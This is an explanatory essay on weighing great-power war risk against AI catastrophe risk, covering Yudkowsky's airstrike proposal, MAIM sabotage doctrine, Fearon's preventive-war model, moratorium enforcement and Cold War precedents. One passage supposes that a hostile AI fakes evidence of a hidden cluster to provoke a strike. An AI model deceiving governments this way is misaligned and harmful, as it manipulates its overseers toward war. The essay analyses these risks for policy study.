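# Weighing the risk of great-power war against the risk of AI catastrophe

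## What does it mean to trade one catastrophe risk against another?

A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which lowering one risk raises another. Doctors face such a choice when they prescribe a drug that has side effects. Governments face one on a far larger scale with advanced artificial intelligence, which many researchers think could kill a great many people or slip permanently out of human control. Some policies to reduce that danger put pressure on a rival state by denying it the chips used to train AI systems or threatening the data centres that house them. The United States and China, the most likely rivals, both have nuclear weapons. Such a policy could make an AI catastrophe less likely but a nuclear war more likely, and governments have to judge whether the reduction in one risk justifies the increase in the other.

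Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, has stated this trade about as plainly as anyone. In TIME magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and make no exception for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be ready to destroy it with an airstrike. He wrote that they should also make it explicit that nuclear-armed allies were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

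Some readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described Yudkowsky as asking states to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept up the research. He answered that he had meant a conventional strike, and that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. His proposal carries a nuclear risk because the data centre's owner may be a nuclear power and may threaten to retaliate, and he wanted the allies to strike even then. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because a rival who wrongly expects them to back down can end up in a war that neither side wanted. His position had not softened by 2025, when he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* describes him as dismissing everything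 short of a binding global shutdown.

The best-known objection, *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* by the pseudonymous titotal (2023), appeared within days on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, titotal granted that the proposal might make sense to someone who puts the chance of doom near 100%, but argued that it makes no sense for the majority, who put it much lower. As an example, titotal imagined China threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States banned AI research within six months, and guessed that the chance of the United States complying is below 1%, because one concession would invite further ultimatums. The United States would more likely speed up its research and hide its data centres. At the deadline China would either back down, having gained nothing, or attack. Either way, the threat would have raised the risk of nuclear war without reducing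 the risk from AI.

titotal added that governments frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war over it would also be frightened enough to try gentler things, such as sanctions or enormous spending on safety research. And a hostile AI could turn the policy to its own ends by faking evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed state.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a sudden ultimatum is a poor model of treaty enforcement. They argued that treaty members would start with requests and move through sanctions before threatening to bomb, and that trying to stop a training run is different from extorting concessions. titotal responded by imagining two treaties, identical except that one contains the bombing clause. The treaties would differ only if a nuclear-armed state built clusters after all else had failed, and the clause would then result in the same ultimatum. titotal conceded that the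 clause might work after an AI had already killed millions, since both sides would then see the clusters as weapons.

The point about compliance seems stronger than the one about near-certainty. A person's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe only limits how much risk a policy could remove. Someone who puts it at 2% can hope to remove two percentage points at most, and someone at 95% can hope to remove far more, but neither gains anything if threats do not stop the training. Whether near-certainty is needed depends on a break-even calculation that weighs the two losses against each other. Near-certainty is also hard to defend. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the thesis of the 2025 book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI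 would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

The vocabulary for such disputes comes from health and environmental regulation. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) calls the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger that the policy itself creates or worsens a "countervailing risk." With airbags, for example, the target risk is death in a crash and the countervailing risk is death from the airbag. Between the introduction of airbags in the 1980s and 1997, driver-side airbags saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, and passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to US government figures cited in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998).

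Graham and Wiener picture the regulator's options as a curve called the risk protection frontier. One axis measures protection against the target risk, the other measures protection against the countervailing risk, and the curve joins the best combinations a society can reach with its present means. Engineers who make airbags inflate less forcefully move along the curve, because fewer children die but more adults do. A "smart" airbag that saves more adults and also kills fewer children pushes the whole curve outward. Wiener calls such an innovation risk-superior, and his main example is antiseptic surgery. In one hospital that Joseph Lister studied, deaths from infection after amputation fell from 45% to 15% once surgeons used antiseptics, so patients faced a less severe tradeoff. Tradeoffs remain on the new curve, though, since early antiseptics also damaged healthy tissue.

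A policy can also fall inside the frontier, meaning that another policy would reduce one risk further without increasing the other. If titotal is right about how governments respond to ultimatums, threatening a nuclear power's data centres is such a policy, because it raises the risk of war without reducing the risk from AI.

Wiener proposes choosing the option that maximises the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in the countervailing risk, or ΔTR − ΔCR. For the passenger-side airbag, that is 164 − 32, a net gain of 132 lives. He compares this rule with two familiar maxims. A regulator who strictly followed "do no harm" would have removed the airbags, sparing 32 children but losing 164 other people. One who ignored side effects would have left the airbags at full force and never looked for a better design. Requiring only that a policy do more good than harm rules out the worst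 choices, but it doesn't help a regulator choose when several options pass.

No level of risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. Patients accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumour but would refuse a headache pill that made them slightly sick. Similarly, nobody can judge whether an extra percentage point of war risk is too much without knowing what accepting it would achieve and what the alternatives are.

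Subtracting one risk from the other is easy for airbags because both are measured in deaths. The risks from war and AI differ in kind, and the estimates of both are guesses. Wiener concedes that his notation leaves out such differences, but adds that refusing to compare risks only means comparing them arbitrarily. At a minimum, each estimate has to combine how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

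It also matters who bears the new risk. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes the book's four types of tradeoff. In a risk offset, the policy causes some of the same harm to the people it is meant to protect, as when an airbag kills a driver. A risk transfer moves the same kind of harm to other people, as when passenger airbags save adults but kill children. A risk substitution replaces one harm with another for the same people, as when less chlorine in drinking water lowers their risk of cancer but raises their risk of infectious disease. A risk transformation changes both the harm and the people who bear it. A threat against data centres could produce several of these at once. If it drives AI research into hiding, that is an offset. For citizens of the threatening state, a higher risk of war is a substitution. For the people of a neutral country,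 who were not consulted and would otherwise have been in no danger from the AI project, it is a transformation.

### Why governments may overlook the second risk

An able official who bore the full consequences of both risks could presumably balance them sensibly. Wiener thinks governments seldom put anyone in that position, and he blames their structure more than the people in them. His evidence comes from hospitals. In a study of more than 30,000 patient records in New York State, 72% of injuries caused by medical care involved no error by a physician. Specialists often lacked each other's information, so one might prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy a colleague had recorded.

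Responsibility for AI and war is divided in much the same way. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, while diplomats and military planners handle the danger of fighting China. An export official can see how much computing power a rule keeps from Chinese laboratories. Any effect on China's willingness to fight is another department's concern, and would appear years later, if at all, mixed with the effects of many other causes. Likewise, a defence planner who argues against a risky strike on a data centre gets neither credit nor blame for what the data centre goes on to produce.

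Wiener also points to selective attention. Each camp accuses the other of it, and both may well be right. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accuses the technology world of dreaming up doomsdays while a real danger arose between nuclear powers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) complain that international relations scholars have studied AI overwhelmingly as a narrow military tool and have neglected the chance that humanity loses control of it.

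Some groups also have more influence than others over how these risks are weighed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 in favour of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and companies like his have the money and access to press such views. People in third countries could also die in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, but they have no comparable lobby in Washington or Beijing. Graham and Wiener call this the problem of omitted voices.

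To remedy this, they want decision-makers to treat "the whole patient", and Wiener suggests umbrella bodies with authority over the specialists. Esty found the advice too abstract and preferred a small central group of experts with power across agencies. For war and AI, the natural place for such authority is the office of the president or prime minister, which is already responsible for both.

### The catastrophes in question

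An AI catastrophe is mass death, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI or its misuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that addresses both extinction caused by a misaligned system and misuse by malicious people. The paper also lists geopolitical instability, which belongs on the war side of the comparison.

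A great-power war is direct fighting between major military powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, distinguish it from civil wars, proxy wars, wars among smaller states and wars between a great power and a lesser one, though they argue that such conflicts can escalate into one. In a nuclear war, at least one side detonates nuclear weapons against the other. The two categories overlap, but the United States and China could fight with conventional weapons alone, and India and Pakistan could fight a nuclear war that no great power joined.

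An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Neither an AI catastrophe nor a great-power war has to be existential. An epidemic that criminals engineered with an AI's help might kill millions and leave civilisation standing, and a nuclear exchange might stop after a few detonations. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, warns against the all-or-nothing habit of equating AI with a sudden thermonuclear war. Comparing the worst imaginable AI outcome with an average war, or the worst imaginable war with an average AI catastrophe, predetermines which risk looks worse.

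Some events fit the definitions of both great-power war and AI catastrophe. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could help start one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information in a crisis. An analyst should count such a war only once. The simplest choice is to record it as war, so that a restriction on AI that prevents it counts as lowering war risk.

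A strike on a rival's data centre would usually be a preventive attack, which aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger later rather than to stop an imminent attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes sabotage, a less overt option, as a form of deterrence.

### Counting the change

Comparing changes in the two risks is misleading unless the changes are given in percentage points. One policy might double the risk of war, from 0.5% to 1%, while another cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth, from 30% to 27%. Doubling sounds like a much larger change, but it adds only half a percentage point of risk, a sixth of the three points that the other policy removes.

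Both figures also need to cover the same period. A steady 1% chance of war each year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, so comparing an annual war risk with a ten-year AI risk understates the war risk roughly tenfold.

The most common mistake in weighing these risks is probably to misjudge what would happen without the policy. Wiener gives the example of workers who strip asbestos from buildings. The danger that the cleanup adds is their risk on that job minus the risk they would have run in another job. Without an AI policy, the world is unlikely to stay as it is today. Rendall and colleagues argue that an unrestrained race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would itself make war more likely, by shortening decision times in a crisis and making each side fear that the other was about to pull ahead. Suppose that the ten-year risk of great-power war is 5% today, that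 the race would raise it to 8%, and that a policy which ended the race by threats would leave it at 7%. The policy adds two percentage points of war risk compared with today but removes one compared with the race, in which case there is no tradeoff. These numbers are invented, but the choice of baseline could also determine whether a real estimate shows a tradeoff.

The baseline also matters for the risk of AI catastrophe. titotal's remark about frightened governments implies that this risk would already be lower than it is now in any world ready to adopt Yudkowsky's treaty, so there would be less of it for the bombing clause to remove.

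Weighing the risk of war against another risk requires knowing how much a policy raises the risk of war, as well as having good grounds to believe that it does. Kempkey and colleagues caution that when they call an increase "highly likely", they are judging only its direction, not its size. An analyst can be quite sure that a chip ban makes war more likely without knowing whether it adds a twentieth of a percentage point or five points.

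Even with estimates in hand, people disagree about how to use them. Those who reason by expected value multiply the probability of each outcome by its badness and pick the policy with the smallest total loss. Those who take a precautionary approach give special weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, and act against them before their probability is firmly known. Deontologists judge acts by duties, rights and constraints as well as by consequences, so they hold that a policy with the better total may still be wrong. titotal's post argues on deontological grounds that if Uganda built an AI to look for a cure for a disease, outsiders would be bombing it for breaking a treaty it had never signed.

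## How could AI policy make a great-power war more likely?

AI policies can lead to war in several ways. A government may attack a rival's AI projects, or race so far ahead that the rival fears for its survival. A group of states may try to force a holdout to obey a moratorium. Even a government that slows its own AI work may upset the balance of power. Export controls on chips can also provoke a rival by putting economic pressure on it, as older sanctions did.

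A war can start if one government concludes that waiting has become more dangerous than acting, even if nobody wants a war.

### Sabotage and strikes on AI projects

The best-known doctrine of sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it.

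*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what a state would do if it saw a rival about to build superintelligence alone. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. The state loses in both cases, so it has a reason to sabotage the project before the rival can finish it. Each side knows that the other would reason this way, and the paper concludes that neither would gain from racing to build superintelligence. It calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

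The attacks escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, tamper with the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or degrade the run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that fails, the state launches overt cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant. The next stage is physical strikes on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. In the final stage, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI and climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between nuclear powers.

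Sabotage of AI projects could escalate into war. Suppose that Chinese hackers ruin an American training run, and the Americans then find them inside the network of the company that supplies the data centre's electricity. The Americans can't easily tell whether the hackers wanted to spoil one AI model or to black out the region at the start of a war, because the preparations look much the same. If the Americans cut the power to a Chinese data centre in return, officials in Beijing have the same problem. Each response may look proportionate to the side that makes it and like an escalation to the other, and after a few rounds one side may launch missiles.

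Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep the contest stable. Governments would spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistook an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They would improve their cyber weapons so that they needed missiles less. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. And they would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them distinguish a rush to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

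Some of these measures have side effects. Putting a data centre in a desert makes civilians safer, but the lower risk to civilians also makes an attack more tempting. Secrecy is also a problem because covert sabotage works best when the victim thinks its training run failed by accident, and a rival who believes that does not learn that trying again could bring more sabotage.

Critics soon raised objections about red lines, observability and timing. They were Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its work on defence; David Abecassis at MIRI; and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

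A bid for superintelligence may be harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. One candidate for the red line is the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. This could begin gradually, as companies hand over more of their research to machines. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. A state that announced this red line would have to say how much automation was too much, and its rival could approach the limit without clearly crossing it.

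Satellites can find a large building with a large power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, and they can't detect a better algorithm. A government might therefore bomb a harmless facility or spare a dangerous one.

Timing may be the hardest of these problems. A government that attacks early acts on weak evidence and gives its rival time to replace its chips. Waiting brings better evidence, but by then the rival may have finished the model and copied it to other sites, where the model could help with the defence. Mutual assured destruction never posed this problem, because retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see.

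Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later broke the case for MAIM into three claims and two conclusions. This breakdown is useful because the argument can fail in several ways, with very different effects on the risk of war. If leaders never come to fear a rival's superintelligence, nobody attacks, but nobody has a reason to hold back either. If they do fear it and attack, and the victim retaliates instead of backing down, the result is the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

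MAIM's proponents reply that building superintelligence raises tension whatever doctrine governments adopt. They say MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and a frightened state would consider sabotage even if nobody had given it a name. This is a fair point, but it supports MAIM as a description more than as a policy. A government that declares sabotage legitimate, stocks up on cyber weapons and plants access in a rival's power grid is changing the situation. Whether this adds to the risk of war depends on whether agreed rules would remove more confusion than the preparations create, and there is no experience to go on.

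### From the think tank to the battlefield

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brought the question closer to official policy with *Superpowers and AGI*. In it, Jacob Stokes, who was on the Obama administration's national security staff, imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. He recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and that it open diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as with allies. Neither the executive summary nor the list of nine recommendations mentions military strikes.

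The talk of strikes comes from press accounts, mainly of an online event a week after publication. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that Stokes said at the event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. According to the article, his written report also says Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI, while weighing the danger of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that bombing data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

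Within days, Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, responded in an article. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reported his argument that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States itself. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu holds no office, so this is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it shows how quickly a proposal to study an option can look like a threat to the other side. Hu said he hoped to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce their intentions in advance for the same reason, so each side in such an exchange thinks it is deterring the other.

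States have already attacked data centres, for other reasons. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to an account from Georgia Tech, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one data centre hit early in the conflict had handled payments for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards reportedly threatened to strike Stargate, a large AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

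These attacks show that a government at war will target a company's data centre, even in a third country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build AI infrastructure is becoming a strategic choice as well as a commercial one. A cluster in the Gulf may be within range of states that could never reach Virginia, and the US government would have to decide whether to treat a strike on it as an attack on the United States.

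Iran's attacks on data centres show very little about what would follow a preventive attack on a Chinese or American AI project. The fighting had already begun, so nobody had to decide whether a raid on a data centre was worth starting a war. Iran had no nuclear weapons and wasn't trying to halt the training of an advanced model. The targets were also different. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, training centres pack together more graphics processors than ordinary cloud facilities, sometimes over 100,000 in a cluster, and may soon need up to a gigawatt for a single run. That makes them easier to find and more dependent on a power supply that an enemy could cut. But we can't tell from damage to a cloud facility in Bahrain how long a government-backed AI programme would take to recover, or whether its owner would retaliate.

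If the same data centres train AI models and serve the armed forces, a strike intended only to stop the training might look like an attempt to blind the defender before a larger attack. In an opinion article reported by Fortune (2026), retired US Air Force general David Deptula argued that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft and space systems.

### Racing for a decisive lead

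A government can also frighten a rival by pulling ahead in AI, even if it leaves the rival's data centres alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly for the sake of safety. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make its systems safe, and could then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war first.

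The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard explanation of why a state like China might attack even though war is so costly. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals who agree on how a war would probably end should both do better by dividing the stakes accordingly than by fighting. But bargaining can fail when one of them expects to be much weaker later. The rising state may promise to be generous once it is strong, but nobody can hold it to the promise, and by then it will have an incentive to ask for more. Because of this commitment problem, the declining state may attack now even though both would prefer a bargain that the rising state could be trusted to keep.

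A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when this happens. Let the total value of whatever the two states are contesting be 1, and let *s* be the part of it that they enjoy before power shifts. Let *p₁* be the chance that the rising state would prevail if its rival attacked now, and *p₂* its chance after the shift. The attack costs the declining state *c*. Attacking now is therefore worth 1 − *p₁* − *c* to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state can at most concede everything until the shift. After that, the declining state can expect to keep only what its reduced strength would win, so peace is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p₂*), leaving aside the costs of any later war. Attacking is the better choice when

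(1 − *s*)*p₂* − *p₁* > *c*

Suppose that the rising state would win a war 40% of the time today and 90% of the time after building superintelligence, and that a tenth of the stake's value comes before the shift. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.40 = 0.41, so the declining state will attack if it expects to lose less than 41% of the stake in the war. If AI would raise the rising state's chance of winning only to 50%, the threshold falls to 5%, and the losses from almost any war would exceed it.

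Nuclear weapons change the answer by raising *c*. The left side can never be more than 1, so a state would never attack if it were certain that doing so would start a nuclear war costing more than everything in dispute. But leaders are seldom certain. If a nuclear war would cost three times the stake and a strike had a 10% chance of causing one, the expected cost would be 0.3, which is below 0.41, so the declining state would strike. At 15%, the expected cost would be 0.45 and the state would hold back. These figures are invented, but they show how much the decision can depend on a leader's guess about whether the other side would retaliate.

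In a 2025 RAND working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine the risk of a preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Their variables include how far leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power and whether an attack would stop that shift without unacceptable consequences. They judge the risk to be low, because a leader would have to hold several demanding beliefs at once, about a technology that nobody has built yet, before ordering an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

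Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept much of this. They say that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if it became evident that the other side's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

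The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Burdette and Demelash describe many things that must all go wrong together, and several of them might do so at the moment Rendall and colleagues describe. In the model, clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would raise *p₂* and shrink *s* at the same time. The low estimate looks right while most leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, but it may not hold if they change their minds.

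Persuading leaders to take AI more seriously could raise the risk of war. Doubt about how powerful AI could become makes governments complacent about losing control of it, but also removes a motive for preventive war. If a campaign convinced two rival governments that the first superintelligence would decide the future, they might negotiate, or one might conclude that it had to strike first. The outcome may depend on whether they hear that everyone would lose control or that the winner would take everything.

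War can also come from honest disagreement about who is stronger, which can lead both sides to expect to win. In Fearon's second explanation for war, each side has private information and a reason to bluff. AI seems well suited to creating these conditions. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of an AI system's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its networks.

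The worst fear is that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence, so that a country with superintelligence could attack without suffering retaliation. Fearon doubts this. In his essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, *p₂* is lower than the enthusiasts suppose, and the case for a preventive attack is much weaker. But even if the fear is mistaken, a government that thinks its missiles are about to become useless may be quick to fire them in a crisis.

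In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability. AI may be less prone than people to the misperceptions that lead to war. A lead might also be short-lived if spies can steal the technology, which would leave less to fight over. These are reasons to doubt that every race ends in a crisis, though a government that expected its lead to be stolen would have some reason to use it quickly.

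Taiwan is where an AI race could most easily turn into fighting. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it while the United States helps to arm it. If both governments believed that access to chips would decide their future, each would have more to lose there, and a crisis that began over something else would be harder to settle.

How much an American race to superintelligence adds to the risk of war depends partly on whether China would race anyway. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing, and they fear that the United States may create the competitor it is trying to beat. In the CNAS report, Stokes similarly writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the fixed goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If they are right, an American decision to race would add to the risk of war by drawing China in.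 American restraint would prevent less of the danger if China would race regardless.

### Enforcing a moratorium on a state that refuses

Under a moratorium, the states that demand a halt also halt. No member has to watch a rival pull ahead, so the commitment problem is much weaker as long as members can verify each other's compliance. A treaty can also set the clear limit that MAIM lacks, such as a maximum cluster size.

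The danger comes from a state that stays out of the agreement. If demands and sanctions fail to close its cluster, members must strike or back down. How far a strike could escalate depends on who owns the cluster. A strike on an isolated country without nuclear weapons might start a regional war. If that country has a nuclear-armed ally, the ally must decide whether to defend a data centre it may not approve of. If the owner is itself a nuclear power, members face the kind of confrontation that Yudkowsky was prepared to accept.

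A government might refuse to join the moratorium because it doubts that AI is dangerous or suspects that inspectors would also spy. A weaker state might see AI as its only chance of catching up. The moratorium also makes refusing more tempting, because a modest project could take the lead once everyone else has stopped. Members would know this, so they would have more reason to act quickly against a project they could have ignored during an open race.

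A moratorium is also likely to get harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. The limit on cluster size would then have to come down, and more facilities in more countries would become suspect. Enforcement might therefore lead to more confrontations in later decades than in the first.

### Slowing down alone

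A country that slows AI development alone reassures a rival that fears being overtaken, but if the rival carries on, power may shift in the rival's favor. The Star cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American frontier models are months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American pause of a year or two could give up the lead.

If one state slows its AI work and its rival doesn't, war could follow in two ways. The rival might grow bolder as its position improved and press a claim, to Taiwan for example, that it would have left alone before. Or the state that had slowed might fear falling behind and attack while it still could. An attack of this kind seems less likely. Most declining powers can't simply decide to stop declining, but a government that has chosen to slow its AI work can speed it up again, which would do it much less harm than a war. It would be tempted to use force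 only if it noticed its rival's lead too late to catch up. More probably, it would rush back into the race, with less time for safety than if it had never paused.

The danger also depends largely on how quickly a country can turn AI into power. In the CNAS report, Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would still have to put AGI to work in its economy and armed forces, at a cost that compared well with the alternatives, and sometimes that would fail. The slower this process is, the longer a country can safely be behind. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to building it, one has it, and both have it. Pausing in the first phase may do a country little harm, but pausing when its rival is close to AGI could be dangerous. He warns, however, that the phases may be hard to distinguish if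 nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. Such investments could make war less likely, because a government that expected to survive falling behind would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

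The table sets these policies against the war risk that would remain without them.

| Policy | Route to war | Main uncertainty | War risk if nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or strikes on AI projects | The victim retaliates, and each side mistakes the other's response for the start of a wider attack | Whether the victim would back down | A race may continue, and frightened states may turn to sabotage anyway, without agreed rules |
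| Racing for a decisive lead | The rival expects to be overtaken and attacks first, or a crisis over Taiwan becomes harder to settle | Whether leaders come to expect a large and sudden shift in power | Lower if the rival is not racing; much the same if it would race regardless |
| Enforcing a moratorium on a holdout | Sanctions and an ultimatum fail, members strike, and the owner or its ally retaliates | Whether a nuclear power stays outside, and how long enforcement must last | The incentives for preventive attack in an open race remain |
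| Slowing down alone | The rival grows bolder, or the slower state panics and attacks | Whether the rival also slows, and how quickly AI turns into power | Each side's fear of being overtaken remains |

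## What happened when states considered force against a rival's weapons programme?

No government is known to have attacked an AI project to stop it from producing a dangerous model, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Several times since 1945, leaders have decided whether to attack a rival before it got the bomb or before its arsenal grew. They weighed the danger of a better-armed rival against the danger of starting a war. Many of their papers are now open, so historians can compare their forecasts with what happened.

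### The Soviet bomb

For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some people wanted it to use that advantage before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an outright attack. Some officials still called for war after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disavowed the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

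NSC-68, a strategy paper that Truman's officials wrote in April 1950, warned that the Soviets might launch a surprise attack once they had enough bombs. It put the moment of danger at 1954, when the Soviet stockpile was projected to reach about 200. The paper still rejected preventive war. It argued that bombing was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Red Army would probably overrun much of Europe and Asia in reply, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. A military committee had estimated in 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender by themselves. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require a war at the most favourable moment, but he publicly ruled out preventive war the following year.

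US forecasts of the Soviet bomb were poor. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place the next month. An attack timed to that estimate would have come almost four years late. The larger fear, a surprise Soviet nuclear attack, never came true, even though the Soviets built thousands of warheads. Historians still disagree about whether the bomb made Stalin bolder, for instance when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But leaving the Soviet programme alone meant living with a nuclear-armed rival for decades, which nearly ended in disaster during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

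### Cuba, October 1962

American spy planes found the Soviets building launch sites in Cuba for missiles that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy and his advisers feared that if they let the missiles stay, Khrushchev would push harder elsewhere, especially in Berlin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a demand that the missiles leave, and kept the strike in reserve.

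Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, looked back on the risk of nuclear war as small, though still much too large for comfort. The estimates differ partly because Kennedy's covered any war with the Soviets, which need not have become nuclear. Even so, Kennedy and Bundy came away from the same meetings with very different impressions of the danger.

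During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence had counted perhaps 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. In 1992 a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, disclosed at a conference in Havana that they also had short-range nuclear weapons, which an American invasion force might have met near the beaches. On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. That day American ships also dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo readied and that a senior colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him, but other accounts differ.

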